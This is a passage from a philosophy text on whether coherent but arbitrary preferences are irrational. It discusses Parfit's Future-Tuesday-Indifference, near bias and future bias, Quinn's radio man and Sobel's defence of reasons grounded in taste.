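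In a 2019 working paper, Nielsen and Rehbeck reported that a majority of participants wanted to follow the axioms and revised their lottery choices to fit when they saw that the choices broke an axiom they had endorsed. They inferred that most of the violations in their sample were mistakes. In the abstract of the published article, they wrote more cautiously of "many individuals". In a shorter online experiment, they also found that mistakes correlated with response times and measures of cognition.

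This is encouraging for a moderate Humean. A participant who changes her lottery choice is criticising it by a standard she accepts, and nobody has told her which prizes to want. She could also have restored coherence by keeping her choice and dropping the axiom. If people had generally done that, it would have been much harder to call their choices mistakes.

The procedure may still push people towards changing their choices. An experimenter shows them that they have broken a rule they just endorsed, so some may revise to seem consistent. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* notes that every method so far has involved some "education" or "preaching", including a rival approach by Humphrey and Kruse that confronts participants more directly. People may also feel differently about different axioms. Someone might be embarrassed by circular preferences but content to break independence.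 Varaine has worked on a replication of the study that focuses on these differences.

The results also don't refute Ahmed, although most participants endorsed rules that he thinks rational people may break. A rule can seem obviously right when stated in general terms, but he gives such impressions little weight. He could ask a participant with circular preferences whether they had ever led her to an outcome she wouldn't have accepted at the start. If they hadn't, she might keep her choices and withdraw her endorsement of transitivity, as the experiment allowed. The 3.6% who endorsed no axioms have no endorsement to withdraw, so a critic who wants to change how they choose will have to show them that it keeps them from getting something they want.

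## Pain on a future Tuesday and coherent but arbitrary preferences

A person's preferences can be fully consistent and still look senseless. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man who cares greatly, and equally, about how pleasant or painful each part of his future will be, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a *future* Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anybody does. If he needs an operation next week, he would rather have an agonising one on Tuesday than a much less painful one on Wednesday. Parfit calls this attitude Future-Tuesday-Indifference.

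Parfit rules out the false beliefs that might explain the man's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. The man knows that the operation will hurt more on Tuesday and that he will be the one who feels it. He knows that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar, and he isn't superstitious about it. He also chooses his means well, since booking the operation for Tuesday is the best way to avoid the pains he cares about.

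His preferences can be coherent. Suppose he scores each operation for pain from 0 to 10, changes the score to 0 if the operation will fall on a future Tuesday, and prefers the operation with the lowest score. Agony on Tuesday scores 0, a dull ache on Wednesday scores 2, and a bad afternoon on Thursday scores 5. Because he ranks the operations by a single number, his preferences can't be circular in the way Maurice's preferences about holidays were. He would also pass Dreier's test, since he sincerely cares whether a pain falls on a Tuesday. And he passes Bruckner's test, at least on Monday, because he then has no more important preference that his indifference would frustrate.

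Parfit makes the remaining charge, that the man cares about the wrong things. He argues that the date is no reason to prefer the agony, and that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason. Broome said that a moderate Humean would have to admit that some differences are irrational to care about. Nearly everyone would count the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday as one of them.

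Parfit uses "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree, and he exempts simple likes and dislikes. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and neither group is irrational. Wanting to eat something because you like the taste can't be irrational, he says, even if it disgusts everyone else, so he would side with Ash about the ice cream. He doesn't criticize whims either, such as Thomas Nagel's example of wanting there to be parsley on the moon. He criticizes people who must undergo one of two pains and prefer the one that they themselves will find worse. Even that preference may be sensible for someone who wants to do penance or to toughen himself, but the Tuesday man has no such purpose.

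A Humean will ask why the date is "no reason". Parfit answers that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, and that a person's reason for doing something is seldom his desire to do it. Someone reads a book because it is witty, for example, and its wit makes it worth reading. But a Humean can say that wit is a reason only for people who want to be amused. The general argument therefore won't persuade her, so Parfit's case depends mostly on the future Tuesday example.

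### Street's reply and Chappell's objection

Sharon Street, who defends the attitude-dependent view, replied in the paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). According to Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street distinguishes two ways of filling in the story and thinks it isn't obvious in either that the man reasons badly.

In one version, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he happily signs the consent form for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he regrets it and tries everything to get out of it. Street points out that his earlier and later selves are then working against each other, with the earlier ones trying to make sure that the Tuesday self suffers and the Tuesday self trying to stop them. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, so we may be reacting to something other than bad reasoning, perhaps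 a feeling that the Monday self is wronging someone.

A clinic could profit from him, much as the travel agent did from Maurice, by charging him on Monday to move the operation to Tuesday and again after midnight to move it to Wednesday. But the clinic can do this because his preferences on Monday conflict with those on Tuesday. Each set is coherent by itself, so a Humean who requires coherence only at a given time has no grounds to criticize either.

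In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is always indifferent to Tuesday pain, even on Tuesdays. Some strange evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle, and on Tuesdays he feels detached from any pain, as a Buddhist monk might when walking on hot coals. He still feels the sensation, but he stays calm and doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way. He is just as indifferent when he looks ahead to Tuesday pains or back on them. Street argues that once we imagine Indy in vivid detail, he no longer seems so obviously irrational, since he is booking an operation he has to have for a day when he won't mind the pain.

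Indy differs slightly from the man Parfit described, who cares about his pain in the normal way when Tuesday comes. Chappell makes the more damaging point that Indy's calm comes from his constitution and doesn't depend on his knowing the date. If someone locked him in a dungeon with no way to tell the date, he might one day notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. So Indy may have only the ordinary preference for pains that won't make him suffer. To test whether it is irrational to care about Tuesdays as such, we need a man whose psychology is the same all week and whose preferences refer to Tuesday by name. If this man mistook a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain would feel as bad to him as ever.

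Chappell then offers Indy a choice that separates the day from the suffering:

- We wait until Tuesday and connect him to a machine that gives him the complete experience of intense suffering. If necessary we first brainwash him into believing that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself.
- We wait until Wednesday and use the machine to make him suffer moderately.

A man who is truly indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays will choose to suffer intensely on Tuesday rather than suffer on Wednesday. Suppose Indy seems indifferent in this way. If he chooses Wednesday, he does mind suffering on Tuesdays, and seemed not to only because he had never suffered on one. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

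Chappell has the better argument about Indy. Street's portrait makes him sympathetic by removing the suffering, and we lose that sympathy once the machine puts the suffering back. Someone on Street's side could ask us to imagine the man who picks Tuesday as fully as we imagined Indy. He screams to be let out, believing that it is Wednesday. Afterwards he learns the date and says sincerely that he would agree to it again. Few of us can picture that mind with any confidence, and perhaps we shouldn't trust our impression of it. But if that keeps us from calling him irrational, it also keeps us from concluding that he isn't.

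However, Chappell acknowledges that he relies on intuition for the final verdict. He restores the example's force but does not explain what mistake the man makes. A Humean can consider the man in the repaired case merely very odd without contradicting herself.

### What the man will want on Tuesday, and Caligula

A Humean might try to explain the man's mistake by appealing to the man's own desires. In Parfit's story, the man will want his agony to stop when Tuesday comes. If that future desire gives him a reason on Monday, he ignores that reason when he books the operation, and a critic can say so without judging what is worth wanting. This kind of answer is subjectivist, meaning that it applies the attitude-dependent view to reasons. *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring* (Shemmer, 2020) discusses what subjectivists should say about future reasons.

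A subjectivist has to explain why a desire the man doesn't have yet, and doesn't care about, should give him a reason now. She could say that it never matters *when* someone has a desire. But then past desires should count too, and Parfit finds it implausible that people should now try to fulfil desires that they once had and will never have again. A woman of forty has no reason to drive a train just because she longed to at seven. The subjectivist could count future desires and leave out past ones, but that also favours one time over another, so she would have to defend it. Or she could say that people have reason to heed their future desires because they care about their future selves. Nearly everybody does, but Parfit's man doesn't care about his future self on Tuesdays.

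So the appeal to future desires gives a Humean an attractive account of what is wrong with the man, though she has to adopt a requirement that doesn't rest on anything he wants on Monday. The requirement is still modest, since he only has to take account of his own later wishes, whatever they are and whatever their worth.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. His beliefs are true and his plans are efficient. We can suppose that he will want this for the rest of his life, so he will never object later to what he does today. On the attitude-dependent view, he has reason to carry on, and his victims' strong objections give him no reason to stop, because he doesn't share their desires.

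Parfit's criticism of the Tuesday man doesn't apply to Caligula either, because it is a criticism of arbitrary lines. Parfit compares the Tuesday man to someone who is generous to anyone in distress within a mile of his home but does little for people a mile and a quarter away, because he cares much less about them, not because he can't afford to help. Parfit calls this pattern irrational, but says that someone with no concern for others at all, though deplorable, may not be. The generous neighbour may therefore be less rational than the one who gives nothing, which is not odd if we keep irrationality apart from vice. The one who gives nothing is morally worse, but he doesn't draw an arbitrary line between the people he helps and those he doesn't.

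Caligula draws no arbitrary distinctions either, since he enjoys suffering wherever and whenever it happens. To call him irrational, a critic has to argue that the suffering of others gives everyone a reason to prevent it, and that Caligula can know this. Parfit mentions the view that reason requires each of us to care about the needs of others, but deliberately leaves it open. So a Humean could concede that indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational and still hold that Caligula is wicked but not irrational, though Broome would ask her why she concedes no more than that.

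### Bias towards the near

Parfit expects readers to object that the Tuesday man is too bizarre to argue about, so he compares him with people who have the extremely common "bias towards the near", which means caring more about the near future than the distant future. Between the two he places an imaginary man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. His only reason is that the longer ordeal is more than a year away. It is difficult to believe that a pain in week 53 matters half as much as the same pain in week 52, and Parfit thinks this attitude is harder to defend than the common bias, in which concern at least varies with distance.

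It is harder to say whether the common bias is itself irrational. Some people who have it predictably change their minds. Parfit describes deciding to rip a plaster off his leg in five minutes' time and then, when the moment comes, easing it off hair by hair. This happens when people discount the next few minutes or days more steeply than later ones, but someone who discounts at a constant rate never reverses her preferences.

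To see the difference, suppose a woman can have either a reward worth 10 at the start of May or one worth 15 at the start of June. She might divide each reward's value by 1 plus the number of months she has to wait, or she might halve it for every month of waiting.

| How she discounts | When she considers the rewards | May reward | June reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by 1 + months | Start of March | 3.33 | 3.75 |
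| Divides by 1 + months | Start of May | 10 | 7.5 |
| Halves every month | Start of March | 2.5 | 1.88 |
| Halves every month | Start of May | 10 | 7.5 |

If she divides, she plans in March to wait for June and then takes the smaller reward in May. A critic can say that she fails to stick to her own plans. If she halves, she wants the May reward all along, so she is consistent over time. But she still gives up a third of what she could have had to get her reward a month sooner. If the bias towards the near is irrational in itself, this can't be because it makes people inconsistent.

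Another old explanation, which goes back to Plato, is that people imagine distant pleasures and pains less vividly, or half believe that they will be less real. The fault would then lie in their imagination or beliefs. Parfit grants that this is often true but doubts that it always is, and he describes a test. A volunteer has to decide whether a certain pleasure would be worth a certain pain. He imagines both as fully as he can before he learns when either will happen, and he knows that a pill will make him forget his decision, so he won't spend a year looking forward to anything. When told that the pain would come at once and the pleasure in a year, he slightly prefers to have neither. The experimenters then correct themselves and say that the pleasure would come at once and the pain in a year. Parfit thinks the volunteer would probably now accept. Vividness can't explain the change, because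 he imagined both experiences before he knew the dates. The test doesn't have to be run, because a Humean only needs such a person to be possible. Parfit names him Proximus.

Parfit thinks the best argument against Proximus is that a pain further in the future will hurt just as much when it comes. The same is true of a pain on a Tuesday. But he warns that people who believe in looking after their own interests can't use this argument, because a pain also hurts just as much when it is someone else's. If Proximus must ignore *when* a pain happens because the timing doesn't change how much it hurts, then those people must ignore *who* has the pain for the same reason.

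### Ten hours yesterday or one hour today

Most people have another bias about time, and few are willing to call it irrational. Parfit imagines being in hospital for a completely safe operation. He can't have an anaesthetic because he has to help the surgeon, and afterwards the staff give patients a drug that makes them forget the last few hours. He wakes up and asks whether he has had his operation. The nurse knows the facts about two patients but can't remember which one he is. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today.

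While the nurse goes to check, he hopes that he was in agony for ten hours yesterday. If he was, he will be greatly relieved, although his life will then contain nine more hours of pain than it otherwise would. The amnesia makes the comparison fair, because he has no painful memories of a past operation, just as he could have none of a future one. In another version, he remembers being in pain yesterday but not for how long. He still hopes that he had five hours of pain and is finished, rather than that he had two hours and faces one more.

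This preference is a form of future bias, which means caring more about future pains and pleasures than past ones. It is a problem for the traditional hybrid view, on which near bias is irrational and future bias is permissible or even obligatory (Greene, Holcombe and colleagues, 2021, *The Rationality of Near Bias toward both Future and Past Events*). If timing makes no difference to how bad a pain is, the patient has no reason to be relieved. If it is fine for him to care whether a pain is over, then timing can matter, and someone who condemns Proximus needs to explain why the distance of a pain can't matter too.

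Parfit rejects the explanation that we care less about past pain because it is pointless to worry about what we can't change. He points out that we also fear future pains that we can't change. A prisoner who knows that he will be tortured this afternoon, whatever he does, doesn't treat the torture as if it were already over. A defender of the hybrid view might answer that we can't adjust our attitudes to every case, and that it is useful *in general* to care more about the future because we can usually affect it. But this defence also excuses Proximus, because it is useful in general to attend to the near future, which we have less time to do anything about.

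A more promising difference is that people can harm themselves by acting on near bias. Proximus can put off an hour of pain today and suffer ten hours next year instead, whereas the patient can't move today's operation to yesterday. Parfit replies that an attitude can be bad for a person without being irrational, as grief can be. He adds that when we say Proximus harms himself, we add up his whole life and give each part equal weight, which Proximus refuses to do. Parfit also denies that future bias is harmless, and thinks we would be happier without it.

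These answers are convincing against anyone who rejects Proximus on the ground that timing can never matter, but they don't much change the verdict on the Tuesday man. A critic can allow that it matters whether a pain is over, or even how soon it will come, because these facts, unlike the name of the day, concern the person's present position in relation to the pain. Time-neutralists, who want equal concern for every part of a life, will reject this concession, but a critic who makes it can share the patient's relief and still think that the Tuesday man is irrational.

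### Phillips on whether future bias can be assessed

Callie Phillips avoids having to either excuse both biases or condemn both, because she denies that future-biased preferences are rational or irrational. In *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, Phillips (2021) starts from the premise that a preference between two alternatives can be rationally assessed only if the person could in principle reflect on both and work out from this which is worth more to her. If she couldn't, as with a choice between sitting on a round square and standing on a round triangle, Phillips thinks it makes no sense to call her preference rational or irrational.

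For pleasures and pains, this reflection has to include every fact relevant to the preference, and the person has to imagine the relevant features from the inside, as experiences she is having. Phillips illustrates the difficulty with a magician who offers you either a wonderful holiday in your past or a merely pleasant one in your future. Most people choose the future holiday over the past one (A1). Her argument, slightly simplified, has four premises.

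1. If you can't adequately represent A1 for the purpose of the preference, the preference isn't open to rational assessment.
2. If you represent the experience in A1 as present, you aren't representing it as past.
3. If the preference is future-biased, representing A1 adequately means representing the experience as past.
4. If the preference is future-biased, representing A1 adequately also means representing the experience as present.

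The third premise is true because a future-biased person's reason for preferring the other holiday is that this one is past, so she can't leave that fact out. The fourth depends on the claim that we can judge how pleasant an experience is only by imagining it as happening. Together the premises imply that nobody can represent A1 adequately, and therefore that no future-biased preference can be assessed. Phillips says a parallel argument applies to pain, and so to the patient in the hospital.

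She considers several ways to avoid this problem. You might compare your whole life with the past holiday to your whole life with the future one. The wonderful holiday then comes out better, but you have stopped thinking of it as past. You might instead judge from your actual position in time, but from there your past doesn't include the holiday. Or you might imagine being someone who has already had it, but then you may end up comparing a holiday you can look forward to with a faint memory. The magician is offering an actual holiday, which you might not remember at all. To correct for this, you have to imagine the holiday as it happens, and then you are no longer thinking of it as past.

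Phillips's weakest step is to require a single representation that both captures what the surgery is like from the inside and places it in the past. The patient can imagine what ten hours of surgery are like from the inside and also believe that they happened yesterday, without imagining them as happening both yesterday and now. People often compare alternatives by moving between thoughts; someone choosing between two flats imagines living in one and then in the other. Phillips considers moving between images and objects that each leaves out what the other contains. But "it was terrible, and it's over" seems to be a perfectly good thought, and it contains everything that the patient's relief depends on. Phillips allows that the best response may be to reject this requirement.

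If she is right, there is no puzzle about why future bias is more respectable than near bias. She accepts that near bias may not be open to rational assessment either if we define it as a preference. But people can act on it, so she proposes to call someone near-biased if they bring about the less pleasant of two experiences because it is nearer. Actions can be irrational, and Phillips says these leave the person worse off. Proximus would repeat that they leave him worse off only if we give his distant future more weight than he does.

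The same reasoning would presumably mean that the Tuesday man's *preference* cannot be assessed, because he too has to think about what a pain is like and when it will happen. His booking could still be criticized. This is surprising, since the booking seems foolish only because of the preference behind it.

### Victoria's changing exchange rates

Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, thinks future-biased preferences can be assessed and are irrational. He denies that a preference is just a disposition to choose, since most of us would prefer that the First World War had not happened, even though we cannot choose that now. He also thinks future bias guides action indirectly, by changing how people trade pleasures and pains for other goods.

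His example is Victoria, who counts five hours of past pain as equal to one hour of future pain, and discounts past pleasure at the same rate. On Friday she is deciding whether to spend a free hour on Saturday sunbathing or mowing the lawn. She values a tidy lawn at 15, an hour of mowing at −10, and an hour in the sun at 10. Once the hour is over, she divides the pleasure and the pain by five, but not the value of the lawn.

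| Option | Value on Friday | Value after the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mowing | 15 − 10 = 5 | 15 − 2 = 13 |
| Sunbathing | 10 | 2 |

So she sunbathes and then regrets it. She has learned nothing new about lawns or sunshine, and she still thinks she chose correctly at the time.

Then Victoria volunteers to clear rubbish from a riverbank. She dislikes the work and measures her contribution by how much she suffers. On Saturday evening she decides that five unpleasant hours would be her fair share. On Sunday, after working for five hours, she reflects that those hours are now in the past and count for no more than one future hour. She had five *future* hours in mind when she set the target, so by this reckoning she owes four more. If she works those and does the sum again, her nine past hours count as 1.8, and she owes another 3.2. She would have to work for twenty-five hours in total before her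 past hours counted as five.

Few people with Victoria's preferences would reason like this. They would say that they had promised five hours and had done them. Dougherty stipulates that Victoria measures her sacrifice by her preferences at the time of asking, and a defender of future bias can reply that this is her mistake. Someone may be glad that her pain is over and still judge the size of her sacrifice by how much it hurt. The sunbathing example is harder to answer, because regret is itself a preference about what to have done. But a harmless regret that she could predict on Friday doesn't clearly call for a change of attitude.

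Dougherty's objection fits a Humean view, since it concerns how Victoria's preferences at different times fit together and doesn't tell her how much to care about lawns. Whether preferences must be coherent over time is open to dispute. People often change their minds without being irrational, but usually because they have learned something or their tastes have changed, whereas Victoria's values shift only because time has passed. Dougherty doesn't claim to have a decisive proof. He accepts that someone may reasonably be more confident that future bias is rational than that the premises of any argument against it are true, but he hopes that several arguments together will reduce this confidence.

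### Why people care less about the past

Philosophers often discuss future bias as though it were a bare preference about time, like the Tuesday man's. The comparison is less apt if the bias depends on something else. In *Future Bias in Action*, Latham, Miller and colleagues (2020) tested whether people discount the past because they can't affect it. They distinguish two forms of this explanation. Evolution may have made us care less about the past in a fixed way, just as it made grass taste bad to us whatever we believe about its nutritional value. Or we may have a more flexible habit of caring less about anything we believe we can't affect. Only the flexible habit should weaken when people think they *can* affect the past.

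Latham and colleagues surveyed 1,462 people and found significantly less future bias in scenarios where participants could affect their own past experiences. This supports the flexible-habit explanation, and they conclude that the bias is at least partly a response to reasons. But the explanation is incomplete, because substantial bias remained even in those scenarios. It also doesn't easily explain why the prisoner awaiting torture dreads a future he can't affect. Participants tended to think their future-biased preferences were correct, unlike the people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment who revised their lottery choices. This makes it harder for a critic to show them that they are mistaken by their own standards.

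The philosopher Craig Callender also tried to explain the bias in a 2012 paper with Suhler. Latham and colleagues read the paper as favouring the fixed kind of adaptation, and Phillips cites it as an attempt to show that future bias, unlike near bias, is rational because we can't change the past. More recently, according to *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias*, Callender has been among those who doubt that the apparent preference is really about time. People may instead be responding to something that merely tends to go with an event's being past or future. If so, they resemble Indy, whose preferences seemed to be about Tuesdays but were really about suffering.

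Memory is one candidate. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* describes experiments by Lee and colleagues (2022) in which participants imagined having had a fictitious virus that causes a week of headaches and memory loss. To prevent future infections, they had either received ten very painful injections during the illness or would receive one in the week after recovering. When the memory loss was permanent, adults tended to hope they had already had the ten injections, as Parfit would predict. When participants expected their memories to return, they were split between the two options. Most of those who preferred the single future injection in this case said that one painful event was better than having to remember ten.

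The strength of the bias also varies between studies. Lee and colleagues found in 2020 that when they raised the number of past pains or pleasures from one to two, about half of the adults stopped preferring the past pain or the future pleasure. Preston Greene's group found that people would accept a past event ten times as bad to avoid a future one. The bias was weaker for pleasures. Participants chose a future event over a past one twice as pleasant, but not over one ten times as pleasant. Some of the disagreement may arise because Greene's participants knew they couldn't currently remember the past events, whereas Lee's 2020 study didn't specify this. Either way, people give some weight to past pain, unlike the Tuesday man, who gives none to pain on a future Tuesday.

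Researchers have also asked whether the bias extends beyond pleasures and pains. The philosopher Caspar Hare predicted that he wouldn't care when his wife was unfaithful to him, only whether she was. *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?* cites a 2020 study by Greene's group as evidence against him. In that study, people preferred to have a community award in the future and the release of embarrassing photographs in the past. But Latham and colleagues say the group's 2020 findings showed no majority with future bias about events of this kind, so the matter seems unsettled.

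People sometimes prefer a bad event to be in the future rather than the past. Latham and Miller (2021), in *Capacity for Simulation and Mitigation Drives Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Time Biases*, tested the hypothesis that people do so when they think they could make the event less bad, and found support for one of its two versions. Such a preference would be sensible, since a pain you can reduce is better than one you have already had in full.

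Some of these explanations would justify the bias and others would undermine it. If people dread a future pain more than they mind remembering a past one, they have less unpleasantness overall when the pain is behind them, and it is reasonable to prefer that. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* reports that this explains at most part of some people's preferences. A competing account is that people feel more strongly about an event, and pay more attention to it, when they imagine it as future. If so, they may prefer ten hours of pain yesterday to one hour today because they imagine yesterday's pain as milder than it was. A Humean could criticise them for this, because they would be mistaken about how bad the pain was.

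Even so, the patient might correct for this, imagine all ten hours as vividly as he can, and still hope that they are behind him. Near bias may come from the same sources as future bias. Latham, Miller and Norton, in *Against a normative asymmetry between near- and future-bias*, observe that philosophers usually assume the two biases have separate causes, which makes it easier to excuse one and condemn the other. If distance in time makes both past and future pain harder to imagine, anyone who corrects Proximus for picturing next year's pain too faintly should check whether the patient is doing the same with yesterday's.

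## The man who turns on radios and wanting with no point

The man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays wants to avoid pain on every other day, so most of what he wants makes sense. In *Putting rationality in its place*, Quinn (1994) imagines a man with a want that seems to make no sense. Whenever he sees a radio that is off, he is disposed to turn it on. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he doesn't mind silence. He sees nothing good in a radio being on.

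The man makes none of the mistakes that a Humean can criticize. He knows which radios are off and how to turn them on. He always prefers a radio to be on rather than off, so his preferences aren't circular. If he hears that a shop across town has forty radios switched off on a high shelf, he looks up the fastest bus and brings a ladder. He has chosen his means well, but the trip still seems to have no point.

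### Quinn's argument

Quinn criticizes the theory that a desire is a functional state consisting in a tendency to act. On this theory, someone who wants a radio on is in a state that leads her to do whatever she thinks will turn it on. The theory doesn't refer to anything good about radios, which suits people who hope to explain action without appealing to values. Quinn's man has only what the theory requires, a tendency to turn on radios.

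1. If desires are only dispositions to act, the radio man has a desire for radios to be on.
2. His disposition gives him no reason to turn on any radio.
3. On this theory, other desires are states of the same kind, so they don't give anybody a reason either.
4. If a person has no reason to pursue an end, pursuing it efficiently isn't yet rational.
5. So instrumental rationality depends on something the theory leaves out, namely some view of what is good about the end.

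The second step relies on our reaction to the case, but most readers share that reaction. If another passenger asks the man why he is carrying a ladder, he can say that he is in a state that makes him turn on radios. This explains the trip in the way a draught explains why a door slammed, but it gives him no reason to make the trip. Without a reason to reach the radios, he has no reason to carry the ladder.

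A Humean can reject the fourth step by treating the rule about means as a coherence requirement, which doesn't imply that the man has any reason to turn the radios on. Efficiency in a pointless project is then an example of what she calls instrumental rationality. The argument is a stronger objection to Humeans who also hold that wanting a thing gives a person some reason to get it. The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon used to think so too, but now thinks that wanting a thing almost never gives a person such a reason.

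The fifth step leaves open whether the man need only *think* his end is good or whether it must *be* good. Sobel (2005) reports in *Pain for Objectivists* that Scanlon thinks Quinn was wrong to suppose that a desire could justify an action if it included a favourable view of its object. People can have such a view and reject it, as an ex-smoker may when a cigarette looks like a good idea to her. Scanlon concludes that any reason she has to smoke must come from what the cigarette is really like. Taken this way, the argument leads towards realism, so a Humean has more cause to resist it.

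### Mud and grass

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) has a similar example. A man asks a woman for a saucer of mud. When she asks what it is for, he says it isn't for anything and he just wants it. She will probably think he is joking. If he had said the mud smelled like the river he grew up beside, she would have understood him at once, even if she found the request eccentric.

Anscombe holds that for us to understand someone as wanting a thing, he must "see what he wants under the aspect of some good" (quoted in *On Desiring the Desirable*, 2009). A man who wants mud may be mistaken about whether it has the good feature he sees in it, but that feature must really be one of the many forms of good. In *Desirability Characterisations*, Gosling examines her related claim that repeatedly asking "Why do you want that?" has to end with an answer that shows the thing to be desirable, after which asking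 again is pointless or impossible. "I like the smell" seems to be such an answer, and "because it's mud" doesn't.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, describes an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on trimmed lawns. He can answer Anscombe's question by saying that he enjoys counting, which may surprise us but tells us what he gets out of it. For Rawls, what is good for this man is roughly what it would be rational for him to want as part of a rational plan of life. Rawls therefore accepts that if the man really can't enjoy anything else, a rational plan for him will give a central place to counting grass.

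Sobel (2019), in *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons*, reports that many philosophers think the man clearly has no reason to count grass, even if he still values it after careful reflection. Sobel finds this odd, since nobody objects to people collecting stamps or watching football. The man could waste his life by counting too much, but a stamp collector could do the same. A critic might answer that stamps have a history and that other people care about them. But someone who likes doing jigsaws alone, and breaks each one up when it is finished, isn't seeking a lasting result or company either. Counting grass seems worse partly because no real person does it as a hobby.

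These examples of seemingly pointless wants raise three different questions. The first is whether the man who asks for mud really wants it, which depends on his state of mind. The second is whether the radio man has a reason to turn on radios, which depends on what counts in favour of doing so. The third is whether either man is *irrational*, and answering the first two isn't enough to settle it. A hiccup, for example, isn't a desire and gives nobody a reason to hiccup, but it isn't irrational.

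Suppose the radio man's disposition gives him no reason to act. If he notices the urge and stays at home, it is hard to say what he has done wrong. If he goes to the shop because he thinks the urge is a good reason to go, he is mistaken, and perhaps irrational if he could have known better. If he keeps missing his daughter's concerts to look for radios, Bruckner could call the preference irrational because it frustrates something that matters more to him. Quinn's example is mainly an argument about where reasons come from, and it doesn't show that the urge is irrational in itself.

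### Whether the radio man wants anything

A Humean can reply that the radio man doesn't have a desire in the ordinary sense, so his case isn't evidence about desires. Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, argue that Quinn's example doesn't include enough detail to settle this. Perhaps the man's arm shoots out whenever he passes a radio, much as some people salivate when they pass a hot-dog stand. If so, Copp and Sobel agree that he doesn't want to turn on radios. But a desire usually involves much more than this, such as thinking about the thing, planning how to get it and objecting when somebody gets in the way. A Humean can say that the man has no desire because he lacks these, and needn't appeal to his lack of a favourable judgment about radios.

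Scanlon thinks the man lacks a favourable view of turning on radios. On Scanlon's account, someone wants a thing when her attention keeps turning to considerations that seem to her to count in favour of it. Copp and Sobel test this by supposing that the man, besides having his impulse, keeps thinking how pleasant it would be if every radio nearby were on, even when none is in sight. They think this could be a second symptom of the same obsession. He might insist that he doesn't believe the thought and isn't even tempted, and the right diagnosis might be a brain tumour.

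They also give examples of desires that involve no thought about reasons. A baby wants its mother to cuddle it long before it has the concept of a reason, and a cat has desires without ever acquiring the concept. In a case from Michael Smith, a vain man walks out of his way to buy his newspaper at a stand where he can see himself in a mirror. He sincerely denies that he goes there for the mirror or that he sees any reason to look at himself.

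Copp and Sobel suggest that to want something is to feel drawn to it or to care about it. A woman on her way to the office stops to smell a rose because she feels like it. She must find the prospect attractive, but they think it over-intellectualizes the case to say she also thinks she has a reason. If the radio man is drawn to radios in this way, he does want to turn them on. He may still say "I have no desire to do this", but they would take him to mean that he doesn't endorse his desire, as ex-smokers often mean when they say they don't want a cigarette.

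Felt attraction doesn't seem to require a judgment of worth, since the baby can feel it. Anscombe might say that we understand the baby only because we know what is nice about being held, and the woman because roses smell good. That is true of what we need to know to understand them, but it doesn't follow that the baby has made the judgment.

Still, the reply doesn't answer Quinn's second question. Imagine that the radio man has all the dispositions Copp and Sobel describe. He thinks about radios at breakfast, plans his routes around them, gets annoyed when a shopkeeper stops him and feels a strong pull towards the knob. But he never enjoys turning one on, and it brings him no relief. Most people would now agree that he wants to turn on radios, but they might still doubt that he has any reason to, because these additions only make the urge stronger and more elaborate. If he got a small thrill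 from each click, he would seem to have a reason, but that reason might come from the thrill.

### Reasons from a favourite flavour

Mere tastes are the Humean's best examples of wants that give reasons although nothing justifies them. Sobel imagines that a friend bringing dessert to a dinner party asks what he would like, and he says salty caramel. The friend is unlikely to reply that this preference is arbitrary and therefore no reason to bring salty caramel. Sobel can't show that it is better than other flavours, but he doesn't need to. His "Modest Claim" is that in matters of taste, a person's favourable attitude gives her some reason to choose what she favours, provided she has an accurate idea of her options. The reason may be slight, and it may come from liking, wanting, craving or some other attitude.

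If the claim is true, an attitude can support a choice even if nothing supports the attitude. This is a problem for critics who object that desires are arbitrary. Sobel compares their objection with the argument in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. God's approval couldn't make torture right, because torture is wrong whatever God thinks of it. If God's attitudes ignored that fact, relying on them would be like spinning a wheel to settle a question that already has an answer. But few people think there is already a right answer to whether Sobel should prefer salty caramel to vanilla. So calling his preference arbitrary is an objection only if we assume what the critic is trying to prove.

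One of Parfit's own views makes it harder to criticize desire-based theories. He argued that a desire gives no reason if we have no reason to have it, so theories that derive all reasons from desires are "built on sand". But he also thought that we have no reasons to like or dislike particular sensations, yet these likings and dislikes give us reasons. Sobel points out that likings are as arbitrary as desires, and that Parfit never explained why one can give reasons and the other can't.

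Scanlon says that the reason to eat coffee ice cream is that you will enjoy it, and that your wanting it is only evidence that you will. Sobel asks what enjoyment is. If it is a particular feeling, like pins and needles, someone could have it and dislike it, and it would be strange to tell her that she had reason to seek it out anyway. If it is whatever feeling a person wants while she is having it, Scanlon's explanation still depends on desire.

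Scanlon accepts that people having a pleasant experience want it to occur. But he says that this wanting changes the experience, and that the reason to seek it comes from the experience as a whole. Sobel asks whether the person has to like the changed experience. If she doesn't have to, she could have reason to seek a feeling she dislikes. If she does have to, her liking again determines whether she has a reason, because two people could have the same feeling when only one of them likes it.

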